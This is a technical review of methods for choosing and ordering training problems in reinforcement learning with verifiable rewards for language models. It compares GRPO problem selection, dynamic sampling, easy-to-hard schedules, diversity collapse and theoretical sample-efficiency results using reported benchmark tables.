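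They also tested a reward for the individual steps of a solution. Like VinePPO, the method scores steps by sampling continuations, here four from each of five points in a rollout. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 points more accurate with this reward than with plain GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all tokens. At equal tokens, the model had made only 50 updates, against 584 with GRPO, and was 14.3 points behind. At equal time it was 7.8 points behind, a smaller gap because generating continuations in large batches takes less time than training on them. In another comparison, which allowed longer answers, the model trained with the step-level reward for as long as GRPO needed for its full budget and was still 3.3 points behind.

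### Small gains on two of six models

The main selection method was the hidden-state predictor, which trains on the candidates with predicted success nearest one half. At equal tokens, the results on levels 3 to 5 were:

| Model | Pairs of runs | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 35% | 44.6% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 22% | 42.1% | +0.8 |
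| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 | 55% | 66.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 62% | 81.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24 | 15% | 26.1% | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 | 29% | 43.4% | −0.4 |

Only the first two gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. They are also small next to what GRPO achieves alone, which is about 10 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 20 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. (Part of those 20 points comes from learning to finish, because the 380-token limit cut off 73% of the model's answers at the start.)

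At equal time, the gains shrink to 1.0 and 0.5 points, since scoring the candidates makes each run longer. Singh and colleagues did not plan the equal-time comparisons in advance. On 24 new seeds of Qwen3-0.6B, the lead was 1.2 points at equal tokens and 0.4 at equal time, a difference from zero that could be chance.

The equal-token gains seem real. They appeared again on 1,543 MATH problems that no earlier run had used for testing (1.1 and 0.8 points) and on GSM8K's grade-school problems (1.3 and 1.1 points). But an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss them or find gains that aren't there. Selection gave the better result in only 42 of the 54 pairs of runs on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen3-1.7B, six pairs showed a gain of 1.0 point, but eighteen new pairs showed none.

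The method draws 24 candidate problems and trains on eight of them, so it moves through the training set three times as fast as ordinary GRPO. To test whether the faster pace alone helped, Singh and colleagues trained on eight problems chosen at random from the same 24. Random choice did about as well as ordinary GRPO. It scored 1.7 points lower than selection on Qwen3-0.6B and about 1 point lower on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the gain came from which problems the method picked.

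Some cheaper rules did less well:

- Using each problem's most recent group result, which takes almost no extra time, gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B at equal tokens and 0.7 at equal time. This is about as much as the predictor gained.
- Using MATH's own difficulty levels gained 0.2 points on the two smallest Qwen3 models, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- Dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points on the same two models, trained on levels 4 and 5.

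Dynamic sampling lost because the groups it discards count towards the token budget, which leaves fewer updates. The gap might be smaller in a comparison at equal training time, which Singh and colleagues do not report for this method. Generating rollouts took only about 40% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's training time, so doubling the rollouts would make a step about 40% longer.

### Selection helped when the problems were too hard

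More mixed groups did not always mean higher accuracy. Selection raised their share by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the usual learning rate, but the largest increase came when Qwen3-0.6B trained on the easy problems of levels 1 and 2, where selection did not improve accuracy. On levels 3 to 5, when selection aimed for a predicted success of 0.85 instead of one half, the share of mixed groups was almost unchanged, but accuracy still rose by 2.4 points over 18 seeds, the same gain as with a target of one half.

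The average predicted success of the candidate problems was a better guide to which models gained. It was 0.42 and 0.40 for the two models that gained, and 0.59 and 0.70 for the two larger Qwen3 models, which did not. When a model fails most of its candidates, those with predicted success nearest one half are easier than average, so selection shifts training towards easier problems. On Qwen3-0.6B, this cut the share of all-wrong groups from 36% to 24%. When a model solves most of its candidates, selection shifts training towards harder problems.

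Singh and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing five settings and then tested it in six further studies, with the predictions fixed beforehand. The last column gives the difference from ordinary GRPO, in points:

| Setting | Predicted success of candidates | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, level 5 only | 0.39 | Gain | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, levels 1–2 | 0.79 | No gain | −0.5 |
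| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | No gain | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | Gain | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, target 0.25 | 0.42 | No gain | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, target 0.25 | 0.40 | No gain | −0.1 |

Five of the six predictions held, but four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common outcome anyway. Only one of the two predicted gains appeared, and no Llama model has shown a significant gain.

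The last two tests are the most convincing because they changed only the target. Aiming for a success rate of 0.25 selected problems that were harder than the average candidate, and the gain disappeared. Accuracy was 2.8 and 1.0 points lower than with a target of 0.5.

These results support training a struggling model on problems it can solve more often. They do not show that one half is the best target success rate, since 0.85 worked equally well on Qwen3-0.6B. A developer can use a short run of ordinary GRPO to check whether selection is likely to help. If the average binary reward stays below one half during that run, a gain is possible. The model's success rate before training is not enough to predict a gain, because it did not separate the settings with gains from those without.

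### A head start that a higher learning rate can match

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, selection's lead over GRPO peaked at 2.6 points after about a fifth of the budget and shrank to 0.8 by the end. Selection therefore mostly saved compute. On both models that gained, it reached GRPO's final accuracy with 78% as many tokens and in about 86% as much time. When Singh and colleagues doubled the budget for Qwen3-0.6B, the lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 (95% interval −0.5 to 1.6).

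A higher learning rate can give the same head start without selection. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised ordinary GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points, matching selection at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy by about 3 points with or without selection. But when the rate started at double and fell steadily to zero, ordinary GRPO finished only 0.5 points behind selection at the original rate. Adding selection to this schedule gained 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Singh and colleagues did not tune any schedule for selection, so tuning might restore some of its advantage.

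The comparison at twice the budget also depended on the verifier. The default verifier accepted a boxed number or, if there was no box, the last number in the response. Under this lenient rule, some models gradually stopped boxing their answers. One Qwen3-4B run ended with an accuracy of 81.4% by the lenient rule but 0.4% when only boxed answers counted, so on a strict test the model would have seemed unable to do the mathematics any more. On Qwen3-0.6B at twice the budget, selection was 2.1 points ahead with the lenient verifier and 0.5 points ahead with a strict one. The lenient figure may have been inflated because ordinary GRPO lost more boxes than selection did, although chance could also explain the difference. Training with the strict verifier prevented the loss of boxes without lowering accuracy, even by the lenient rule.

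### Why developers report larger speedups

Reaching the same accuracy with 78% of the tokens is a speedup of about 1.3, and taking 86% as long is a speedup of about 1.2. Developers of selection methods often report speedups of 2 or more. Some of the gap comes from their choice of baseline.

*Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRESO, which skips problems with a record of uniform groups, cut total training time by a factor of up to 2.0 compared with dynamic sampling on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Late in the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only about 20% of groups were mixed, so dynamic sampling had to generate about five times as many rollouts as it used. GRESO's saving is worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise use dynamic sampling, but each step still takes more compute than a step of plain GRPO. In Singh and colleagues' study, the rule based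 on recent group results is similar to GRESO and gained 0.6 points over plain GRPO.

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) compares a small network that predicts which problems will be useful with both dynamic sampling and random selection. Training with the network took 28% to 47% less time than with dynamic sampling. Random selection needed 1.4 to 2.0 times as many steps as the network, though each step with the network took slightly longer because the language model wrote longer responses. The average gain was 1.6 to 1.9 points on mathematics, close to Singh and colleagues' result for Qwen3-0.6B, and 4.1 to 5.7 points on logic problems. This difference suggests that the type of task also matters.

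Some reported speedups measure only how quickly a method selects problems, not how quickly the whole run finishes. Gao, Kim and colleagues report in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* that their success predictor found problems of middling difficulty 12.1 and 16.9 times faster than screening with rollouts on two training sets. Over a whole run, this can save at most the time that screening would have taken.

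Short comparisons, such as the 100-step one by Gu and colleagues, can also make the gain look larger. In Singh and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the advantage after a fifth of the budget was three times the final advantage. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which also trains a network to select problems, plots accuracy against steps, time and generated tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, so its comparison does not rely on one measure.

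Not every large figure comes from uneven accounting. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* gave its method, VIGOR, the same number of rollouts per step as GRPO. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach a target accuracy, but this was VIGOR's largest improvement, and the target came after only 50 steps. On programming problems, VIGOR matched GRPO's final score with 33% fewer rollouts, a speedup of about 1.5. VIGOR allocates rollouts to each problem in stages, so the result may not apply to methods that only choose problems. *CurES* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports gains over GRPO of 3.3 points with a 1.5B model and 4.8 points with a 7B model. The 1.5B gain is about four times what Singh and colleagues found at the same size, so model size cannot fully explain the difference.

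Larger models and longer answers change the costs. Singh and colleagues capped answers at 768 tokens or fewer, and ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B spent about 60% of its time on updates. But Zhang and colleagues write that generating answers typically takes most of the time. *HeaPA* (2026), which favours problems at the edge of a model's ability, also found that generation took most of the time with an 8B model, while choosing problems took less than 0.002% of training time. With longer answers, even the hidden-state predictor would add relatively little time, so the equal-time gain would move closer to the equal-token gain, but not enough to turn a speedup of 1.3 into one of 2.

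Training length could have a bigger effect, but the direction is unclear. In the comparison at twice the budget, Qwen3-0.6B went through its training set only about 2.4 times. Longer training produces more uniform groups, so selection can avoid more wasted rollouts. These groups are also fairly predictable. Zheng and colleagues found that over 90% of the problems with a uniform group in one pass had already had one in an earlier pass. But the lead on Qwen3-0.6B faded with more training. Selection also brought no gain at success rates above one half, which is where a model ends up once it has learned to solve most of its problems. Testing this would take a comparison at equal compute over many passes, ideally with a model of at least 7 billion parameters.

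### Training on solved problems makes answers less varied

Many passes over the same problems can also harm the model in ways that pass@1 does not measure. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. By the end, 64% of the problems had seven or eight correct rollouts, up from 16%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but pass@1 on MATH500 stayed at about 72%.

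On two harder test sets, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues explain this by looking at how much an update can still add. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k at the rate

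k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If p is 1/8, pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places, so more training on that problem can't improve it. The training can, however, concentrate the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for pass@256, almost every update on a problem with even one correct rollout in eight is *overtraining*.

This is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts does not show that p is close to 1/8. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% has about a 1.6% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only about 40%. The formula also treats each problem separately, although training on a solved problem may teach a method that helps with an unsolved one.

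In an experiment that supports the main idea, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with a particular number of correct rollouts. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests, while training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it. GRPO could not be used for this experiment because it makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead used rewards of +1 and −1, and did not cancel them when every answer in a group received the same reward. Each wrong answer in an all-wrong group then becomes less probable, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried.

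They turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@16 and weights the updates accordingly. By their formula, a problem with no correct rollout in eight gets a weight of 6.0. One success gives 2.1, two give 0.66 and three give 0.19. With four or more, the problem is left out. The method therefore excludes exactly the problems that most selection methods look for, those the model solves half the time. The results, in percent, were:

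| Test | Measure | Base model | GRPO | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH500 | pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

On both tests, GRPO scores higher with a single attempt and boundary gating scores higher with 256. The AIME gap at 256 attempts is five problems out of 30. The boundary-gating runs also cut the weight of correct answers to 0.3, which accounts for some of the gain. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 was 68.7% with ordinary updates, 74.6% with the reduced weight alone and 78.5% with the reduced weight and boundary gating together, which only matches the base model.

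Simpler measures recover part of the loss. With the reduced weight, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% and lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. Leaving out problems with six or more correct rollouts gave a pass@256 of 77.2% and a pass@1 of 37.9%. On MinervaMath, however, leaving out those problems lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 35.0%. These results all come from one training set and 7B-scale models.

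Selecting problems near a success rate of one half also reduces training on nearly solved ones. In Singh and colleagues' runs, this did not noticeably reduce the variety of answers over eight attempts. On Qwen3-0.6B, pass@8 rose by 0.9 points at the normal budget, so the model solved a few more problems and also solved familiar ones more often. Singh and colleagues did not measure pass@256, where Chen and colleagues found most of the damage.

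## Ordering problems from easy to hard

A selector that targets a success rate of one half moves to harder problems as the model improves. In an *easy-to-hard schedule*, the developer sets the order directly by ranking the problems by some measure of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps, and training on the easy ones first. The ranking usually stays fixed, so the schedule can move to harder problems before the model has learned to solve the easier ones.

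The simplest schedules spend a set number of steps on each difficulty level. Others raise the difficulty once the model's recent success rate passes a threshold. That rate should measure correctness alone, because including a format reward would inflate it, as also happens when problems are selected by success rate.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to spell words backwards. Training started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones when the model's performance over 20 steps exceeded 70%. A second run drew words of all lengths at random. The model trained in order of length learned faster and, after one pass through the data, did better on 500 held-out examples, even on the longest words. The comparison covers only one simple task, and it doesn't show whether random order would have caught up with more training.

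### Ranking problems by how easily errors can be fixed

A problem with a low success rate can still be easy to learn. *Scheduling Your LLM Reinforcement Learning with Reasoning Trees* (2025) illustrates this with two problems. Most solutions to the first fail, but they go wrong in the same few places, and fixing two of these would raise accuracy by 75 percentage points. About half the solutions to the second succeed, but the errors are scattered, and two fixes would raise accuracy by only 25 percentage points.

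Before training, the base model writes a branching set of solutions to each problem, which is used to score the problem. The solutions split four ways at the start and again after every 200 tokens, giving 256 endings. The score is the largest gain in accuracy from keeping only the best branch at up to four branching points. Reinforcement learning then uses all of the roughly 17,000 competition problems but weights their updates between 0.5 and 2, favouring high-scoring problems early in training and low-scoring ones later.

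The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Order | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 44.3 | 40.7 |
| Easy to hard, by success rate | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| Easy to hard, by tree score | 48.5 | 44.5 |

The "linear" and "sigmoid" versions of the paper's tree schedule give the same weights under the published formulas, although they are supposed to shift the weights at different speeds. The weights depend only on how the problems rank, and under both formulas the ranking stays the same for the first half of training and then reverses. If the code follows these formulas, the difference between the two versions' scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (47.1% and 48.5%) is noise. The tree schedule's gain over plain GRPO looks larger than that noise, but its lead over ordering by success rate may not be.

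Reversing the order lowered the scores to 45.7% and 44.7%, so the direction seems to matter here. The best result came from one of five weight ranges, and the other four scored between 46.3% and 47.3%.

Building the trees took 22.7 hours on eight H20 GPUs, which added 49% to the training time. Trees with 27 endings added only 7% and kept 3.2 of the 4.0 points gained. The comparison with plain GRPO does not count the time spent building trees.

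### Keeping the hardest problems throughout

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, describe a schedule that drops easier problems instead of adding harder ones. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B on 470,000 worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning to competitive programming in two stages:

1. *Broad stage:* 9,000 problems for 32 steps, with eight rollouts per problem.
2. *Hard stage:* the 72 hardest problems of LiveCodeBench v6 for 64 steps, then the 50 hardest for 32 steps, then the 25 hardest for 32 steps. The paper gives the number of rollouts per problem as 64 in one place and 80 in another.

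The 25 hardest problems therefore stay in training for the whole second stage. Pass@1, in percent, was:

| Training | LiveCodeBench 08–11 | LeetCode contests | Codeforces contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 60.2 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| Plus broad stage | 62.5 | 60.3 | 11.2 |
| Plus both stages | 69.9 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Plus hard stage only | 63.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Plus all 175 LiveCodeBench v6 problems | 50.6 | 29.6 | 10.5 |

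Zhu and colleagues conclude from the last row that easy problems weaken training and can make it collapse, but that run also skipped the broad stage and used a shorter length limit. To isolate the effect of problem choice, they would have needed to run the second stage on all 175 problems with everything else unchanged. The Codeforces test has only 33 problems, so the gain from the hard stage there is about two problems.

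A smaller experiment supports the idea that a problem's starting success rate differs from how easily a model learns it. Zhu and colleagues trained on four problems, with eight rollouts each, for 60 steps. Two problems that started at 16% and 22% reached about 80%. A third rose from 12% to 37%, and the fourth stayed at 12.5%. A selector based only on starting success rates would have treated the last two alike.

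### No gain over random order

The most systematic comparison found no reliable benefit from ordering. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models from three families, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on generated problems whose difficulty they could set exactly:

- word problems with one to five reasoning steps
- sums of two to ten quantities described in words
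- puzzles about three to six characters who each always lie or always tell the truth

They tested the models on harder problems of the same kinds, with up to 18 steps, 19 quantities or 10 characters. Besides random order, they tried four schedules. In two, the models trained on one difficulty level at a time, from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The other two started at one end of the range and gradually added the remaining levels. Every schedule had the same number of updates.

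These are the GRPO results, in percent, on the hardest test problems:

| Model | Task | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 or more steps | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 or more steps | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11 or more steps | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 or more quantities | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 or more quantities | 10 | 87 | 85 |
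| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 or more quantities | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training made a large difference in most rows, but the order of the problems had almost no effect. The other schedules, including hard to easy, gave similar results, as did PPO and supervised training on worked solutions.

Mordig and colleagues compared only final accuracy, so a schedule could still have sped up learning. They also used no triggers. Their experiment therefore does not contradict the faster learning in Stojanovski and colleagues' run, but it makes that run's higher final score look less general.

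### Supervised training has no consistent winner

Two other studies used only supervised training on given solutions. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on three tasks. Their "mixed" schedule moves from easy to hard but draws half of each stage's problems at random. Accuracy, in percent, was:

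| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 |
| Generated arithmetic problems | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| Programming | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

A different schedule scored highest on each test, but only the Sudoku test, with 1,000 problems, is large enough to distinguish the best schedule from the worst. The other two tests have 200 problems each, and their gaps of 2.7 to 4 points are well within the margin of error.

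Ding and Ye explain the differences by how much training on one difficulty level helps another. If gᵢ is the average gradient for level i, they define

relative transfer from level j to level i = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

A value of 1 means a small training step on level j reduces the error on level i as much as a step on level i itself, and a negative value means the step on level j increases that error. The product in the numerator is the same kind that Li and colleagues' probe measured between programs. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept helping with the easier ones, so a schedule could safely end on hard puzzles. On the other two tasks, this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed continued training on easier problems.

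They then built a sampler that measures the transfer every 25 steps and brings back the levels that benefit least from the current one. It scored 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%, higher than every fixed schedule on all three tasks.

In mathematics, neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order is consistently better either. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 worked solutions. When they ordered the problems by number of reasoning steps, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.9% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with hard-to-easy order and 60.4% with easy-to-hard order, compared with 62.5% for random order. On the harder MATH problems, easy-to-hard order scored highest, at 21.9%. For Mistral-7B on MATH, random order beat all eight orderings based on problem difficulty.

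These results have little bearing on the main argument for easy-to-hard schedules in RLVR, which is that under a binary reward, a hard problem gives no learning signal until the model solves it. A supervised model gets a signal from the same problem at the first step because it sees the solution.

### Turning a product into a sum

Suppose a solution requires six choices in a row, each among ten options, and the untrained model picks at random. It finds the full solution about once in a million attempts. If training can reward the first choice alone, the model succeeds about once in ten attempts. Each later choice also takes about ten attempts once the model has learned the earlier ones, so the six stages together need about 60 attempts to produce one success each.

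Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, make this argument precise. If direct training needs C^L samples and a developer can split the task into L stages that each need about C, then

direct cost / staged cost = C^L / (L × C)

One way to create the stages is to train on the first step of the solution, then the first two, and so on. Another is to supply the opening of a correct solution and shorten that opening at each stage.

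They prove the saving for a simplified transformer that chooses among d inputs at each of k steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, direct training needs at least d^(2k+2) samples, while staged training needs at most (k + 1)d². Each stage needs d² samples instead of d because a wrong choice can still lead to the right final answer by luck, and training needs extra samples to distinguish it from the right choice.

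In a simulation, the model had to find three secret positions among eight bits and report whether the sum of the bits at those positions was odd. Staged training succeeded with 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The untrained model gives every permitted next step the same probability.
- It can already carry out each step, and training changes only which inputs it attends to.
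- Staged training has a verifier that can check the answer to every intermediate subtask, while direct training can check only the final answer.
- Direct training makes one large update, while staged training makes one per stage.

The proof compares staged training with training on the full problem alone. Experiments usually compare an easy-to-hard order with a random mixture of easy and hard problems, and the proof does not cover that comparison.

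Bu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on three practical tasks. Pass@1, in percent, was:

| Task | Before training | GRPO alone | Increasing depth | Shrinking hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| MATH | 0.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Blocksworld (plan how to rearrange blocks) | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Both kinds of staging helped on Countdown, but each scored below plain GRPO on one of the other tasks. With 256 attempts, shrinking hints scored higher on Countdown (75.7% against 66.3%) but lower on Blocksworld (12.4% against 19.7%). These gains are far from exponential. The starting score on MATH is also far below the lenient score that Du and colleagues measured for the same model, so part of the improvement may come from answer formatting.

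### Saving rollouts by training on failures

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a benefit for a different kind of curriculum, which doesn't require ranking problems by difficulty. The learner checks which problems its current model fails and concentrates training on those.

Let d measure the complexity of the set of models that training can choose from, and let ε be the error rate it should reach. Suppose the starting model writes a correct solution to each problem with probability at least 1/C. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of rollouts needed is

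- dC/ε without selection
- dC + d/ε with selection

Without selection, the learner has to find correct solutions to about d/ε problems, using about C rollouts for each. With selection, it needs that many rollouts for only about d problems. For C = 1,000 and a target accuracy of 99%, the total falls by a factor of about 90, from 100,000d rollouts to 1,100d.

The method comes from *boosting*, an older technique that trains a series of models. Each new model is trained with more weight on the problems that earlier ones got wrong, and the models then vote on the answer. In the supervised version, the combined error shrinks geometrically as models are added, even if each model is right on only three-quarters of its own weighted set of problems.

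The theorem assumes that the models are deterministic and that some model in the set is perfect. It also assumes that the starting model can find a correct solution to each problem, so it doesn't apply to problems whose success rate is zero. Developers normally train one model with GRPO rather than combine a series of models by vote, so the factor of 90 does not predict the results of ordinary training. The theorem supports spending fewer rollouts on solved problems, but not ordering the rest from easy to hard.

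### How a random mixture can order itself

A random mixture can produce its own easy-to-hard order in reinforcement learning, because uniform groups drop out of the update. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets every reasoning step right, and that all problems use the same kind of step. Its success rates are then:

| Accuracy per step | 1-step problems | 5-step problems | 20-step problems |
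|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | about 0.0001% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

At first the one-step problems, with success rates near one half, give the strongest signal, and the 20-step ones give almost none. As training on short problems makes each step more reliable, the five-step problems and then the 20-step ones give the strongest signal. This progression is an *implicit curriculum*, since the developer never changes the order of the data.

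Bu and colleagues cite a proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues that fits this account. On graph problems, a model quickly learns to solve longer examples if its training data includes enough short ones. If the data has only long examples, the learning signal is exponentially weak.

Training can stall if the hard problems are still out of reach when the model has mastered the easy ones, because the answers in nearly every group then get the same reward. This fits the plateaus that *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* derives for such mixtures. Mastering the easy problems also doesn't help with the hard ones if the two use unrelated skills.

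### Whether the theory predicts the results

Staging should help most when the alternative is to train only on hard problems that the model almost never solves. In the earlier graph and Manufactoria experiments, related easier problems made the hard ones learnable, which fits this prediction. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the easier graphs in at random, so their model needed easier problems but did not need them in a particular order.

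The implicit curriculum also predicts Mordig and colleagues' negative result. Their random order included every training level, and neighbouring levels required nearly the same skills. The lowest starting success rate in the two arithmetic tasks was 4%, for Llama-3.2-1B adding ten quantities. If the model had that success rate on every such problem, 28% of groups of eight would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The model could therefore learn from even the hardest training problems at the start, which left little for a schedule to add.

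The backward-spelling experiment fits less well, because its random order also included short words. A schedule could still have saved rollouts by leaving out long words until the model could learn from them. That would explain the faster learning. It would also explain the higher final score if the random run stopped before it had finished improving, which a longer run could test.

None of these theories explains the gain from reasoning trees. The training problems came from a general mathematics collection, so most of them didn't build on one another, and training in random order also included them all. The tree score may identify problems that the model can learn to solve in a few updates, which the theories don't model. It would help to repeat the comparison with several seeds and give plain GRPO the extra 49% of training time.

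Zhu and colleagues' hard stage resembles Rajaraman and colleagues' selection because both concentrate on problems the model still fails. But the theorem is about how many rollouts a model needs to reach a given accuracy, and the hard stage used at least eight times as many rollouts per problem as the broad stage. The hard stage's higher scores could come from the extra rollouts as well as the choice of problems.

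In the *POPE* experiments, adding easier problems left the model solving fewer hard ones, which goes against a simple version of the implicit curriculum. The theories assume that easier problems teach skills needed for harder ones, but a success rate or difficulty label does not show whether they do.
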